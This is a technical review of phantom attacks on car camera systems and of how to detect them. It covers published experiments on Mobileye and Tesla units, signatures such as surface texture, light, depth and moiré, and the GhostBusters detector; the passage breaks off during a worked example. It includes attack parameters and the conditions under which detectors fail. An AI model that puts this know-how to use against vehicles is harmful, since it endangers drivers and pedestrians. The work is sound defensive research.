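# Detecting camera spoofing by the signatures of phantom objects

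## Phantom attacks on cameras and the task of a phantom detector

Camera spoofing means showing or feeding a vision system an image that makes it register something false. A phantom is a depthless or injected image of an object, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian, that the system treats as real. It may come from a projector, a roadside screen, or a signal injected into the camera or its data. In a phantom attack, someone deliberately uses a phantom to make the system react, for example by braking. A split-second phantom appears so briefly that a driver is unlikely to notice it.

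Most research on phantoms concerns advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the cameras and software that warn a driver or take over some of the braking and steering. One defence is a phantom detector, a second model that checks whether an object detected by the car's software is real. Researchers train these detectors on recordings of phantoms, which differ from real objects in measurable ways, such as brightness and depth. An attacker can use a projector, screen or technique that nobody has recorded, so a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how well it recognises phantoms unlike its training examples.

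### Why an object detector accepts a picture

The object detector is the model that finds and labels signs, pedestrians and vehicles in a camera frame. Developers train it on images in which people have marked the real objects, until it finds and names those objects accurately enough. The model learns visual features such as outline, edges, proportions and colours, and a decent projection of a stop sign reproduces nearly all of them. If the training images include no projected signs labelled "phantom", accepting one never counts as an error, so training does not teach the model to tell projected signs from real ones.

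Even without an attacker, Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, labels photographs of people in advertisements as pedestrians. The project website of *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Ben Nassi, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, therefore describes phantoms as a flaw in how these models learn, which a programmer cannot patch like an ordinary software bug.

### Tests on commercial cars

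The same group ran the best-known experiments on commercial products, starting with the Mobileye 630 PRO. This add-on unit has a camera behind the windscreen and a small display for warnings and speed limits, but it cannot brake or steer. *MobilBye* reported the first results in June 2019, and a workshop paper by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, described the experiments in February 2021.

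For most of the tests, they projected a speed-limit sign onto a white screen, drove a Renault Captur at about 25 km/h, and changed one property of the sign at a time. The Mobileye missed signs smaller than 16 cm across and read larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. Colour made no difference, and the unit accepted even a black-and-white sign. It rejected all seven altered outlines, among them a triangle, a star and an arrow. They also tried 21 speed values, most of them absent from real roads. The unit ignored 15, but it read 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. These results are roughly what one would expect of a system that matches outlines and digits, both of which a projector can supply.

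A 100 ms projection fooled the Mobileye, but shorter ones failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate. The attack worked at all hours, but best in the evening and at night, when less ambient light washes out the projection. In a final demonstration, a drone carrying the projector displayed a 90 km/h sign on a building along a city road with a 30 km/h limit, and the display in the passing car showed 90 km/h.

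The Tesla Model X itself acted on the phantom. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested HW 2.5 and its successor HW 3, the hardware behind Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. On a closed road, they projected a picture of a pedestrian in front of an HW 2.5 car with cruise control set to 18 mph, and the car braked to 14 mph. This was a demonstration, with no success rate over repeated runs.

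The Model X also carried radar and ultrasonic sensors, which would not detect a flat image on the road as an obstacle. The group explains the car's reaction by a "better safe than sorry" policy that relies on the camera when the sensors disagree, but this is an outside guess at Tesla's design. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the self-driving company Cruise, objected that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would have defeated the trick. The group did not test any car with lidar, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) has since described coordinated spoofing of camera and lidar.

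To find out how long a phantom must be visible for the car to recognise it, the group placed a white screen two metres in front of the Model X and projected 24 videos of a stop sign at 24 frames per second. In the first video, the sign appeared for one frame of each second, about 41 ms, and moved one frame later with every repetition. In the second video it lasted two consecutive frames, and so on up to a full second. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms, or ten frames. However, the long displays had few trials. The one-frame sign appeared 24 times, the eleven-frame sign 14 times and the full-second sign once. The experiment tested recognition but not braking.

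The billboard experiment showed the phantom for longer. In *Demo: Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube for nine consecutive frames, which they give as 500 ms. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. A Model X with HW 3, approaching with Autopilot engaged, detected the sign and stopped in the road. The group chose 500 ms for this attack, a little above the duration at which recognition had become reliable.

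Sources differ on whether another reported figure, 125 ms, applies to the Mobileye or the Tesla. The October 2020 *Wired* article, which Ben-Gurion University republished as *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, gives an eighth of a second (125 ms) for the Mobileye and 0.42 seconds for the Tesla. The project website instead reports that a 125 ms stop sign halted the Tesla. That conflicts with the 500 ms in the group's own account of the billboard test, and 125 ms is more likely a Mobileye figure, since it is close to the 100 ms from the projector tests.

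All of this hardware dates from 2020 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the projector or billboard tests on newer cars. The closest test is an informal trial reported by InsideEVs, in which a Tesla Model Y with HW 3 failed to detect a fake wall and a Cybertruck with the newer HW 4 stopped for it. The wall was a physical obstacle, however, and a car that is better at detecting walls may still brake for a projected pedestrian. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers production cars, but with altered physical signs instead of phantoms. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. Sign recognition in production cars can evidently still be deceived, but it is unknown whether phantoms still work on the current generation.

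### Projected lane markings on a small robot

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested a much smaller vehicle, the Yahboom X3, a wheeled research robot that follows a track by camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. In each run, the robot drove normally for five seconds before they projected false lane lines in front of it for eight seconds.

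Steering deviation is the absolute difference between the steering value under attack and the average in undisturbed runs. Over ten trials it averaged 0.274 on the robot's own steering scale, compared with a baseline of 0.018. The robot's processing time and frame rate barely changed, so a monitor that tracks only the computer's workload would not have detected the attack.

The robot had one camera and no defences, and it drove in steady indoor lighting. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure its true path or count lane departures. The experiment is useful mainly because it extends the problem beyond signs and pedestrians. The robot had no object detector. A neural network turned each image of the road directly into a point to steer towards, so a phantom detector that relies on labelled objects would have nothing to examine.

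### Three families of spoofing

The experiments above cover two of the three ways to put a phantom in front of a vision system:

- **Projection onto a surface.** A projector throws the image onto a road, wall, tree or vehicle. The surface shows through, and daylight weakens the picture.
- **Display on a screen.** The image appears on a billboard or television, which emits its own light. An attacker who has broken into an internet-connected billboard need not be anywhere near the road.
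- **Injection.** The attacker adds image content through the lens, the sensor electronics or the data stream. There may be no false object in the scene for a driver or passer-by to see.

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, built an injection attack. Their tool manipulates the network traffic between a car's camera and its driver-assistance software to insert fake stop signs or red lights into the video. The software then stops the car as it would for a real sign, and the attacker never has to send commands over the better-protected network that controls the vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues similarly replaced their robot's camera frames with synthetic road images. This caused an average steering deviation of 0.342, somewhat more than the projector caused.

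A model that has learned to detect odd surfaces can use the traces of brick in a sign projected onto a brick wall. It may have little evidence to use when the sign is inserted into the video file, because an inserted sign carries no such traces.

All three families can create an object where none exists. A separate group of attacks alters a real object so that the system misreads or misses it. A familiar example is putting stickers on a stop sign. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) disturbs the reading of a real traffic sign with near-infrared light, which is visible to cameras but not to people. The sign in such an attack has real depth, a real surface and a sensible position, so most of the evidence that usually exposes a phantom is missing.

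Creating a false sign also seems easier than hiding a real one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign until, for example, the car passes its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent its detection throughout the approach, whereas a false sign may need to be detected only once. This storage would also let a split-second phantom influence a car well after the image has gone, although the study addresses sign attacks in general, not brief projections.

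### Where a phantom detector sits

*Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a patent application, sets out a typical arrangement:

1. The camera captures a frame.
2. The object detector finds an object that would affect driving, such as a stop sign.
3. The software cuts out the object, and in some versions its surroundings, and passes the crop to the phantom detector.
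4. The phantom detector returns a verdict, real or phantom.
5. A decision module combines the verdict with the rest of its information and chooses whether to warn, brake or carry on.

The verdict is advice to the decision module, and a manufacturer can choose how much weight to give it. The best-known model of this kind, GhostBusters, comes from the Ben-Gurion group and combines several small networks. A phantom detector in this position needs no change to the object detector, but it can check only the objects that the object detector finds. If an attack hides a real pedestrian, step 2 yields no object for the phantom detector to check.

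A phantom detector can mistake a phantom for a real object, which may make the car brake unnecessarily, or flag a real object as a phantom, which may make the car ignore a stop sign or a person. The second error is worse in many situations.

### Measuring a phantom detector

Most phantom detectors score each object, and the designer sets a threshold above which the detector labels an object a phantom. The invented counts below show the results at one threshold. In this example, the only phantoms in the training data came from projectors.

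| Test objects | Flagged as phantom | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phantoms from familiar projectors | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Phantoms from an unfamiliar screen | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Real signs | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of phantoms that the detector flags. For the familiar projectors it is 190/200, or 95%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real objects that it flags, here 20/10,000, or 0.2%. A lower threshold flags more phantoms but also more real objects, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

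The AUC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen phantom scores higher than a randomly chosen real object, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The measure is convenient for comparing models, but it includes thresholds that no car could use, such as one that discards a tenth of all real signs. Two detectors with the same AUC can have very different TPRs at the very low FPRs that driving requires.

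Transfer is how well the detector works on devices, scenes or spoofing methods absent from its training data. In the example, the TPR at the same threshold falls from 95% on familiar projectors to 60% on the new screen. Pooling all 300 phantoms would give a TPR of 83% and hide the drop, so a test of transfer has to report results on unfamiliar phantoms separately.

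## Finding what distinguishes a phantom from a real object in an image

A signature is a measurable property of the image that differs between phantoms and real objects. Nassi and colleagues list seven aspects of a detected object where these differences appear: size, angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. They made the list by comparing hundreds of phantoms with real objects by eye, and it may be incomplete. Screens leave further traces, such as moiré, the false stripes that appear when a camera's pixel grid samples a screen's pixel grid. Injected phantoms leave different traces, in the lens, the shutter or the electronics.

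*Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* gives test results for context, surface, light and depth. For each aspect, a small neural network classified real and projected road signs from that aspect alone. The reported true positive rates (TPRs) apply at a threshold where the network flagged no real sign in the test set. A single odd-looking real sign can raise that threshold and lower the TPR, so a low TPR does not mean that the signature is absent. For size, angle and focus, the application gives reasons but no measurements.

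### Size, angle and focus

An object's height in the image is f × H/Z, where H is its real height, Z its distance, and f the camera's focal length in pixels. The examples below use f = 1,000 pixels, which is about right for a camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 65-degree field of view. A 60 cm sign at 20 m and a 30 cm sign at 10 m are then both 30 pixels high, so a detector cannot tell from a single frame that a phantom is the wrong size unless it gets the distance from another source. The patent application proposes two cameras that point the same way and measure distance by comparing their views. A single moving camera can also estimate distance from how fast the object grows in the image.

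Size might have exposed the phantom in the Tesla billboard test. A 42-inch television is only about 52 cm high, so the stop sign in the corner of its picture must have been smaller than even a 60 cm road sign. Size does not reveal a phantom if the attacker projects the sign at its regulation size. Size is also a weak signature for pedestrians, because children and adults differ in height.

A flat object looks more or less skewed depending on its position in the frame and the direction it faces. Road signs normally face the traffic, so a sign's position roughly predicts its skew. A projected sign has the wrong skew for its position if the projector is aimed obliquely at the wall or the wall runs alongside the road. An attacker can correct the skew by distorting the picture in advance so that it looks right from one viewpoint, as anamorphic street art does. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that YOLOv5,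 a common object detector, classified anamorphic road art as vehicles.

The correction works only near the chosen viewpoint. Suppose a picture lying flat on the road imitates a box 65 cm tall standing 15 m ahead, as seen by a camera 1.3 m above the ground. The picture must stretch from 15 m to 30 m ahead. After the car has driven 5 m, the picture looks 20% taller than a real box would, and its top edge looks 20% narrower. Several frames can therefore reveal a distortion that is not visible in the first.

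A level road also limits how tall a picture on it can appear. The picture cannot extend above the horizon, which crosses every upright object at the height of the camera. If the camera is 1.3 m above the road, a standing adult's head should appear above the horizon, so a picture on the road cannot show it in the right place.

A projector's lens focuses its picture only over a limited range of distances. When the surface is uneven or at an angle to the beam, parts of the picture fall outside that range and blur. The most useful evidence is a soft-edged object on a surface whose texture is sharp, because motion or a badly focused camera would blur both. This signature disappears on a flat surface that faces the projector, and it fades with distance from the camera. At 20 m, one pixel covers 2 cm, so the camera cannot register a blur much narrower than that.

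### Context and surface

Projectors and screens need a surface, which is often in an odd place for the object shown. A sign may appear without a post, or a pedestrian may float above the ground. Checking the object's surroundings alone caught only 4.9% of projected signs without a false alarm. Real signs hang from gantries, walls and the backs of lorries, so unusual surroundings are weak evidence. An attacker can also choose a believable spot, such as the middle of the road for a phantom pedestrian, where it is most important to detect a real one.

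Context becomes more important when the phantom is printed. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a road sign hidden in a printed advertisement, such as one on the side of a bus. The Mobileye 630 PRO read the sign as genuine. A printed sign adds no light to the scene and has no screen pixels, and its printing dots are far too small for a car camera to resolve at road distances. The surrounding advertisement is therefore one of the few clues left.

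The surface signature comes from the wall, tree or vehicle underneath the picture. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, model the colour that the camera records at each point as

g = V × z + b

Here z is the red, green and blue light from the projector, V is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the surface returns those colours, and b is the background light's contribution. V changes from point to point, for example between the brick and mortar of a wall, so an area that should be plain red shows a brick pattern.

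This aspect performed best of the single aspects with a legible result, catching 79.6% of the projected signs without a false alarm. But the phantoms in those recordings fell on only nine surfaces, and the figure could be quite different on others. A smooth, evenly coloured surface, such as a projection screen or the side of a white van, removes most of the evidence. Distance also removes fine texture. A mortar joint 1 cm wide fills one pixel at 10 m and less beyond that. Dirt, graffiti and the shadows of leaves can also make a real sign look as if another surface were showing through.

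### Light

In the model above, the signal sent to the projector lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the camera records roughly the background light b, and any higher value adds to it. A projector therefore cannot make a surface darker than it already is, and the black parts of a projected sign are the wall as it looks under the ambient light.

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected patterns onto a real stop sign to hide it from object detectors. A sticker on the sign can be black or white, but most of their projections came out reddish because the red paint still determined the colour.

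The same model gives the contrast between the white and black parts of a phantom. A matt surface scatters a fixed share of the incoming light, its reflectance ρ, evenly in all directions. Let E_ambient and E_projector be the light falling on it from the surroundings and from a white area of the projection, both in lux. The white parts then have a brightness proportional to ρ × (E_ambient + E_projector), and the black parts to ρ × E_ambient. Dividing the first by the second gives

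contrast = 1 + E_projector/E_ambient

The reflectance cancels out, so a dark wall gives the same contrast as a pale one. The table below applies the formula to an illustrative projector that puts 200 lux on the surface, using sunset and sunny-day light levels from Lovisotto and colleagues.

| Conditions | Ambient light (lux) | White-to-black contrast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dim street at night | 5 | 41 |
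| Overcast sunset | 40 | 6 |
| Clear sunset | 400 | 1.5 |
| Dull day | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| Sunny day | 18,000 | 1.01 |

The patent application puts daytime light at 1,000 to 2,000 lux, which fits shade or heavy cloud better than sunshine. The night-time figure is an upper limit, because real projectors leak some light into the black areas.

A painted sign whose white paint reflects 80% of the light and whose black paint reflects 5% has a contrast of 16 at any light level. A phantom from the 200 lux projector has more contrast than the sign on a very dark street and far less by day. At about 13 lux of ambient light, their contrasts are equal, so contrast can't be used to tell them apart.

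Headlights can help distinguish a phantom from a real object because they add to the ambient light on the surface. If they add 20 lux as the car approaches the phantom on the dim street, the phantom's contrast falls from 41 to 9, while the contrast of the matt painted sign would stay the same. The patent application also proposes shining a light, such as a camera flash, at the object to check how it responds.

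An object detector can still accept a low-contrast phantom, as the daytime Mobileye tests by Nassi and colleagues showed. In the stop-sign experiments, about 800 lux of projected light hid the sign from three of the four networks in more than 99% of frames when the ambient light was 120 lux, which is a contrast of 7.7 by the formula. At 600 lux of ambient light, the contrast drops to 2.3, and the attack became much weaker. Hiding a sign is a different task from creating one, but both depend on how bright the projected light can be relative to the ambient light.

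A phantom may also be too bright for the time of day or for a shaded spot, especially if it is shown on a screen, which emits its own light. Brightness is harder to judge than contrast because cameras adjust their exposure. The camera that Lovisotto and colleagues used to measure projected colours shortened its exposure from 33 ms at 120 lux to 9 ms at 600 lux, so the same pixel value represented different amounts of light. Changing the exposure doesn't affect the contrast ratio as long as no part of the image saturates, but the ratio should be calculated from raw sensor data because cameras usually change the brightness of some tones more than others when they produce the finished picture.

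Their camera also took a few frames to settle after a projection began, so a split-second phantom may disappear while its recorded brightness is still changing.

The patent application gives the TPR for light alone as "0.0.17", a misprint that could mean 1.7% or 17%. Either would be low, given that the application elsewhere describes light as a prominent difference between real and projected signs. A few unusually bright real signs could explain the low rate, since the threshold has to be high enough to pass all of them.

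### Depth

As a car drives forward, the scene spreads outwards in the image from the point towards which the car is heading. Nearby things spread faster than distant ones. Take an object at distance Z whose image lies r pixels from that point. If the car moves forward by a small distance ΔZ, the object shifts outwards by about

r × ΔZ/Z pixels

With r = 200 pixels and 0.5 m of travel (one frame at 54 km/h and 30 frames per second), a pedestrian 15 m away shifts by 6.7 pixels and a wall 40 m away shifts by 2.5 pixels. A real pedestrian in front of the wall therefore moves about 4 pixels relative to it. A phantom pedestrian projected onto the wall moves 2.5 pixels with the wall, however large and close the figure looks. A phantom projected onto the road moves with the road, so its far end shifts less than its near end.

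The formula also shows when the signature disappears:

- The shift is zero when the car is stationary.
- It is tiny near the centre of the spreading motion. At r = 10 pixels, the pedestrian moves 0.33 pixels and the wall 0.13, which few cameras could tell apart reliably. Unfortunately, this is where a person directly in the car's path appears.
- A real pedestrian standing right beside a wall moves almost exactly as the wall does.
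- A phantom visible in only one frame leaves no pair of frames to compare.

Garcia and de Queiroz, in *Face-Spoofing 2D-Detection Based on Moiré-Pattern Analysis*, mention an earlier face-recognition method that uses the same principle. It compares the motion of different parts of a face, which varies more on a real head than on a photograph. This works at arm's length, where the nose is noticeably closer to the camera than the ears. On the road, a person 30 cm deep at 15 m produces a difference of only about 0.13 pixels between front and back in the example above. A 4 m long car with its near end at 15 m produces about 1.4 pixels. For a pedestrian, almost all the usable evidence comes from the gap in depth between the person and the background.

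Road signs are hard to distinguish from phantoms by depth because all parts of a sign, real or phantom, are at nearly the same distance from the camera and move together in the image. The two can differ only at the edge, where a real sign moves differently from its background if it stands well in front of it. A real sign bolted to a wall moves with the wall, and one seen against clear sky has no background texture for the software to track. A phantom projected on a narrow tree trunk or a parked van, however, moves differently from the scenery behind it, as a real sign might. In the tests on projected signs, the depth network detected 15.0% without a false alarm. The application reports no separate figure for pedestrians or vehicles, where depth should work better.

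### Moiré, flicker and the edge of a screen

A screen shows its picture on a regular grid of pixels, and the camera samples that picture with its own grid. Sampling a fine pattern too coarsely produces a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. Suppose each screen pixel appears 0.9 sensor pixels wide, so that ten screen pixels span nine sensor pixels. If the first sensor pixel falls on the bright middle of a screen pixel, the second falls slightly further along the next one, and so on through the dark gap until the tenth falls on a bright middle again. The image therefore has a stripe every nine sensor pixels. In general, if a screen pixel is p sensor pixels wide and p is close to 1, the stripes are p/|1 − p| sensor pixels apart.

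The stripes are often coloured. As *Towards Efficient and Scale-Robust Ultra-High-Definition Image Demoireing* (2022) explains, both grids handle red, green and blue at alternating positions, so the misalignment changes each colour by a different amount.

The spacing depends strongly on distance. If the camera in the example moves 5% closer, p rises to 0.947 and the stripes spread from 9 to 18 pixels apart. At p = 1 they become infinitely wide and disappear. *A Systematic Scheme for Measuring the Performance of the Display-Camera Channel* (2015) notes that even a small vibration changes the pattern considerably. In a moving car, the stripes should therefore change from frame to frame. This change is itself a clue, but a detector that has learned one stripe pattern will probably miss the others.

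Garcia and de Queiroz measured how moiré fades as each screen pixel covers fewer sensor pixels. They displayed 50 photographs of faces on laptop, tablet and phone screens, and photographed the screens from 10 to 40 cm away in 12 combinations of screen, camera and distance. Their program looks for isolated peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, where a regular grid concentrates its energy. It detected every screen when each screen pixel covered more than two sensor pixels. It was less reliable between one and two sensor pixels, and at 0.92 the peaks could vanish. The program flagged none of the 50 original photographs.

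The stripes in the 0.9 example would be faint because each sensor pixel averages the light over its whole area. At this scale, that leaves about a tenth of the grid's contrast, even with a perfect lens. From further away, each sensor pixel covers several screen pixels, and the grid blurs into an even surface.

To find the corresponding distance on the road, multiply the focal length in pixels by the spacing of the screen's pixels. This gives the distance at which one screen pixel covers one sensor pixel:

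- A 42-inch full-HD television has pixels about 0.48 mm apart. With f = 1,000 pixels, the distance is roughly half a metre.
- A coarse LED billboard with dots 10 mm apart reaches the same point at 10 m, and two sensor pixels per dot at 5 m.

A longer focal length increases these distances in proportion. *UniDemoiré* (2025) also notes that screens with more widely spaced pixels produce moiré at a greater distance. For the television in the Tesla test, moiré would have appeared far too late to be useful. Moiré is more promising for detecting phantoms on large billboards with widely spaced pixels, although nobody appears to have tested it on phantoms at driving distances.

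Compression can also erase the stripes. Garcia and de Queiroz tried their program on 200 frames from compressed, low-resolution videos of screen and photo attacks, and it detected none of them. A car that uses moiré should therefore examine raw or lightly compressed frames.

Moiré can come from real objects as well as screens. Niu, Guo and Wang (2021), in *Moiré Attack (MA)*, list fabrics and striped buildings among everyday sources, and *Stitched Panoramas from Toy Airborne Video Cameras* (2013) shows it on corrugated roofs. The shape of the pattern can help identify its source. *Fabric Image Demoiréing Benchmark from Synthesis to Restoration* (2026) found that screen moiré extends over large areas and stays much the same when the displayed picture changes, whereas fabric moiré follows the weave and folds of the cloth. Genuine electronic signs are harder to tell from phantoms. A variable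 speed-limit sign is itself a grid of lights, so moiré can show that a sign is on a screen but not that it is a phantom.

Refresh flicker is also an imperfect sign of a phantom. Many LED panels control their brightness by switching on and off faster than people can see. A short camera exposure may catch more of the bright phase in one frame than in the next. For example, a panel that flickers 100 times a second appears to pulse 10 times a second when filmed at 30 frames per second. An exposure of 33 ms covers more than three cycles and averages out most of the difference, so flicker may be harder to detect at night, when exposures are longer. Genuine LED signs and traffic lights can also flicker.

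The edge of the screen, such as the television's rectangular frame in the Tesla test, is a simpler clue. A phantom detector can use it only if its crop extends well beyond the sign. As the car moves, the frame should shift against the background while the sign stays fixed relative to the rest of the picture on the screen. The clue disappears if the billboard fills the crop or has a dark border that blends into the night, and some real signs have rectangular backing boards that look similar.

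### Signatures and the conditions that hide them

In the table, "measured" means someone has tested the signature separately, and "argued" means its value rests on reasoning or general optics. The TPRs are for projected road signs, with no false alarms on the real signs in the test set.

| Signature | Cause | Required input | Conditions that hide it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Picture larger or smaller than the real object | Two cameras, or several frames | Correct size; objects that vary in size | Argued |
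| Angle | Surface does not face the camera as the object would | One frame; several for anamorphic pictures | Surface facing the traffic; picture corrected for the viewpoint | Argued |
| Focus | Parts of the surface outside the projector's focal range | One sharp frame | Flat surface facing the projector; long distance | Argued |
| Context | Picture placed where a surface was available | One frame with the surroundings | Believable position | Measured: TPR 4.9% |
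| Surface | Texture and colour of the material underneath | One frame, close crop | Smooth, plain surface; long distance | Measured: TPR 79.6% |
| Light | Projector adds light to the scene; screen emits its own | One frame, preferably raw data | Ambient light that gives the contrast of paint; saturated pixels | Measured, but TPR misprinted |
| Depth | Picture moves with the surface that carries it | At least two frames from a moving car | Stationary car; object straight ahead; flat signs | Measured: TPR 15.0% |
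| Moiré | Camera grid samples the screen grid | One frame, preferably raw data | Fine screen pixels; long distance; blur; compression | Measured on face photographs at 10 to 40 cm, not on roads |
| Flicker | Screen brightness varies within its refresh cycle | Several frames, preferably raw data | Long exposure; steady light source | Argued |
| Screen edge | Display ends in a visible border | One frame with the surroundings | Border outside the crop or lost in darkness | Argued |

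## Building a detector from specialised networks: GhostBusters

Most signatures reveal few phantoms on their own, and each disappears under some conditions. GhostBusters, the phantom detector that Nassi and colleagues published in November 2020, therefore combines four of them: context, surface, light and depth. A separate small neural network, called an expert, processes each signature, and another network, the combiner, merges the experts' outputs into one decision.

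*Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the same design with details of the data and training. The group's patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, adds the image sizes and network layers. Together they give enough detail to rebuild most of the detector.

The separate expert networks in GhostBusters are meant to keep weaker evidence in use alongside the most obvious differences between real and projected signs. The group argues that a single network trained on crops of both, though simpler, would rely mainly on the most obvious difference, such as brightness. It might then miss phantoms of ordinary brightness, and an attacker would need to imitate only one property.

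### Preparing the four inputs

The procedure starts when the object detector finds a sign in a colour frame of, for example, 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. The software then makes four pictures from that frame, with the sizes given in the patent application:

| Expert | Area of the frame | Processing | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | One ninth of the frame, centred on the sign | Blank out the centre | 128 × 128, colour |
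| Surface | Close crop of the sign | Rescale only | 128 × 128, colour |
| Light | Close crop of the sign | Keep the highest of red, green and blue | 128 × 128, one value per pixel |
| Depth | One ninth of the frame, in two consecutive frames | Calculate motion and show it as colour | 128 × 128, colour |

The context expert's crop covers one ninth of the frame, or 640 × 360 pixels if the crop keeps the frame's proportions. The software shrinks the crop to 128 × 128 pixels and blanks a central square of 45 × 45 pixels, so that the expert can judge only the surroundings. The blank corresponds to about 225 × 127 pixels of the original frame.

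A blank of fixed size works only at some distances. A camera with this resolution and a 65-degree field of view has a focal length of about 1,500 pixels, so a 60 cm sign closer than about 7 m would extend beyond the blank. At 40 m, the blank covers an area 6 m wide and 3.4 m high, which hides much of the signpost, probably the most useful part of the surroundings. Scaling the blank to the object detector's bounding box would avoid both problems.

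**Surface and light.** The surface expert receives a full-colour crop of the sign. For the light expert, the software replaces the three colour values of each pixel with the largest one. A strong red of (190, 30, 30) becomes 190, so red and white areas come out about equally bright. Averaging the values would give 83. The colour crop contains all the information in the light picture, so the surface expert can also learn to rely on brightness, and the two experts are only partly separated.

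**Depth.** The software compares the frame with the previous one and estimates how far each pixel has moved, which is called optical flow. It uses an algorithm by Gunnar Farnebäck, which approximates the brightness around each pixel by a quadratic function of the position x:

I(x) ≈ xᵀAx + bᵀx + c

The matrix A describes how the brightness curves, the vector b its slope, and c its level. If the patch moves by d between the frames, b changes from b₁ to b₂ = b₁ − 2Ad. Solving for the movement gives

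d = −½A⁻¹(b₂ − b₁)

Where the picture has no texture, A is close to zero and the estimate becomes unreliable. At night this affects the sky and unlit walls.

The software then turns the motion into a colour picture, in which hue shows direction and brightness shows speed:

hue = θ × 180/(2π)

brightness = 255 × (m − m_min)/(m_max − m_min)

Here θ is the direction in radians, m is the distance moved in pixels, and m_min and m_max are the smallest and largest distances in the crop. The formula for direction printed in the application takes the arcsine of vertical motion divided by horizontal motion, which is undefined when the vertical motion is larger. The two-argument arctangent, the standard function for this purpose, works for every direction.

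The brightness formula rescales each crop separately, which removes the effect of the car's overall speed but keeps the pattern of motion. But when the car is stationary, the same rescaling stretches tiny measurement errors over the full brightness range, so the depth picture is mostly noise.

The application's description uses the wide crop for depth, while its claims describe a crop of the sign itself. The wide crop makes more sense because it includes the background that the sign's motion has to be compared with.

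### Collecting the images

The group filmed from a dashcam and made three datasets:

- **Real signs**, filmed while driving around city streets at night.
- **Phantoms**, filmed while driving past 40 types of traffic sign projected onto nine surfaces.
- **Surroundings**, a set of 20,658 road images with blanked centres, used only for the context expert. The "good" examples had a sign in the centre before the blanking, and the "bad" ones did not.

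They ran a version of the object detector Faster R-CNN on the first two sets to find and crop the signs. This produced 25,540 images, 20,432 for training and 5,108 for testing.

The context expert learns where signs normally stand without training on any phantoms, so it cannot memorise the nine surfaces. But its negative examples are random pieces of road scene, such as the middle of the road or the sky. An attacker would choose a more plausible place, so the expert trains on an easier task than detecting a real attack.

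For anyone repeating the work, Nassi and colleagues suggest mounting the projector on the roof of the filming car. The phantom then stays at a fixed position in the frame, which simplifies labelling, and it lands on many different surfaces as the car moves. But a depth expert trained only on these recordings could learn that phantoms do not grow, and miss those from roadside projectors. As the car approaches a wall, a phantom from a roadside projector grows in the image with the wall, while one from the roof projector stays almost the same size because its picture spreads with distance at the same rate as the camera's view. The training set therefore also needs phantoms from a stationary projector.

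### Training the experts and the combiner

All four experts are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over an image to find local patterns. In the layout from the patent application, the first three layers have 16, 32 and 64 filters and work at resolutions of 128 × 128, 64 × 64 and 32 × 32. The remaining layers reduce the result to 16 numbers, then four, and finally two scores, for "real" and "phantom".

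The group trained each expert separately to give the right label from its own picture. They went through the training images 25 times in batches of 16, using Adam, a standard training algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.001. This amounts to about 32,000 adjustments of the network for the surface, light and depth experts.

They then trained the combiner on the experts' inner activations, the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its answer. The application takes these from each expert's four-number layer, so the combiner receives 16 numbers for each sign. These contain more information than four verdicts. For example, the surface expert could classify two signs as phantoms, one because of a brick pattern and the other because of a patch of dirt. Its activations could differ between the two, so the combiner can learn to treat them differently.

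If the combiner is trained on the same images as the experts, it may come to rely too heavily on an expert, because experts are usually more accurate on images they were trained on than on new ones. Training the experts on part of the data, then the combiner on the rest, avoids this. The published descriptions do not mention such a step.

### A projected sign on a brick wall

This invented example uses the sizes above. At night, a projector at the roadside projects a 60 cm speed-limit sign onto the end wall of a building. The wall faces the traffic, 15 m ahead of the car and 3 m to the side. The car drives at 54 km/h, and its camera records 30 frames per second. At this distance one pixel covers 1 cm of the wall, so the object detector finds a sign 60 pixels across.

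The **context expert** receives a crop covering 6.4 m by 3.6 m of the scene, with the middle blanked out. The rest shows bricks on all sides and no post. Few signs in the training data are likely to look like this, but some real signs hang on walls, so the expert's output only weakly favours "phantom".

The close crop shows about eight rows of bricks across the white face of the sign, separated by mortar lines one pixel wide. A painted metal sign has no such pattern, so the surface expert gives a high phantom score.

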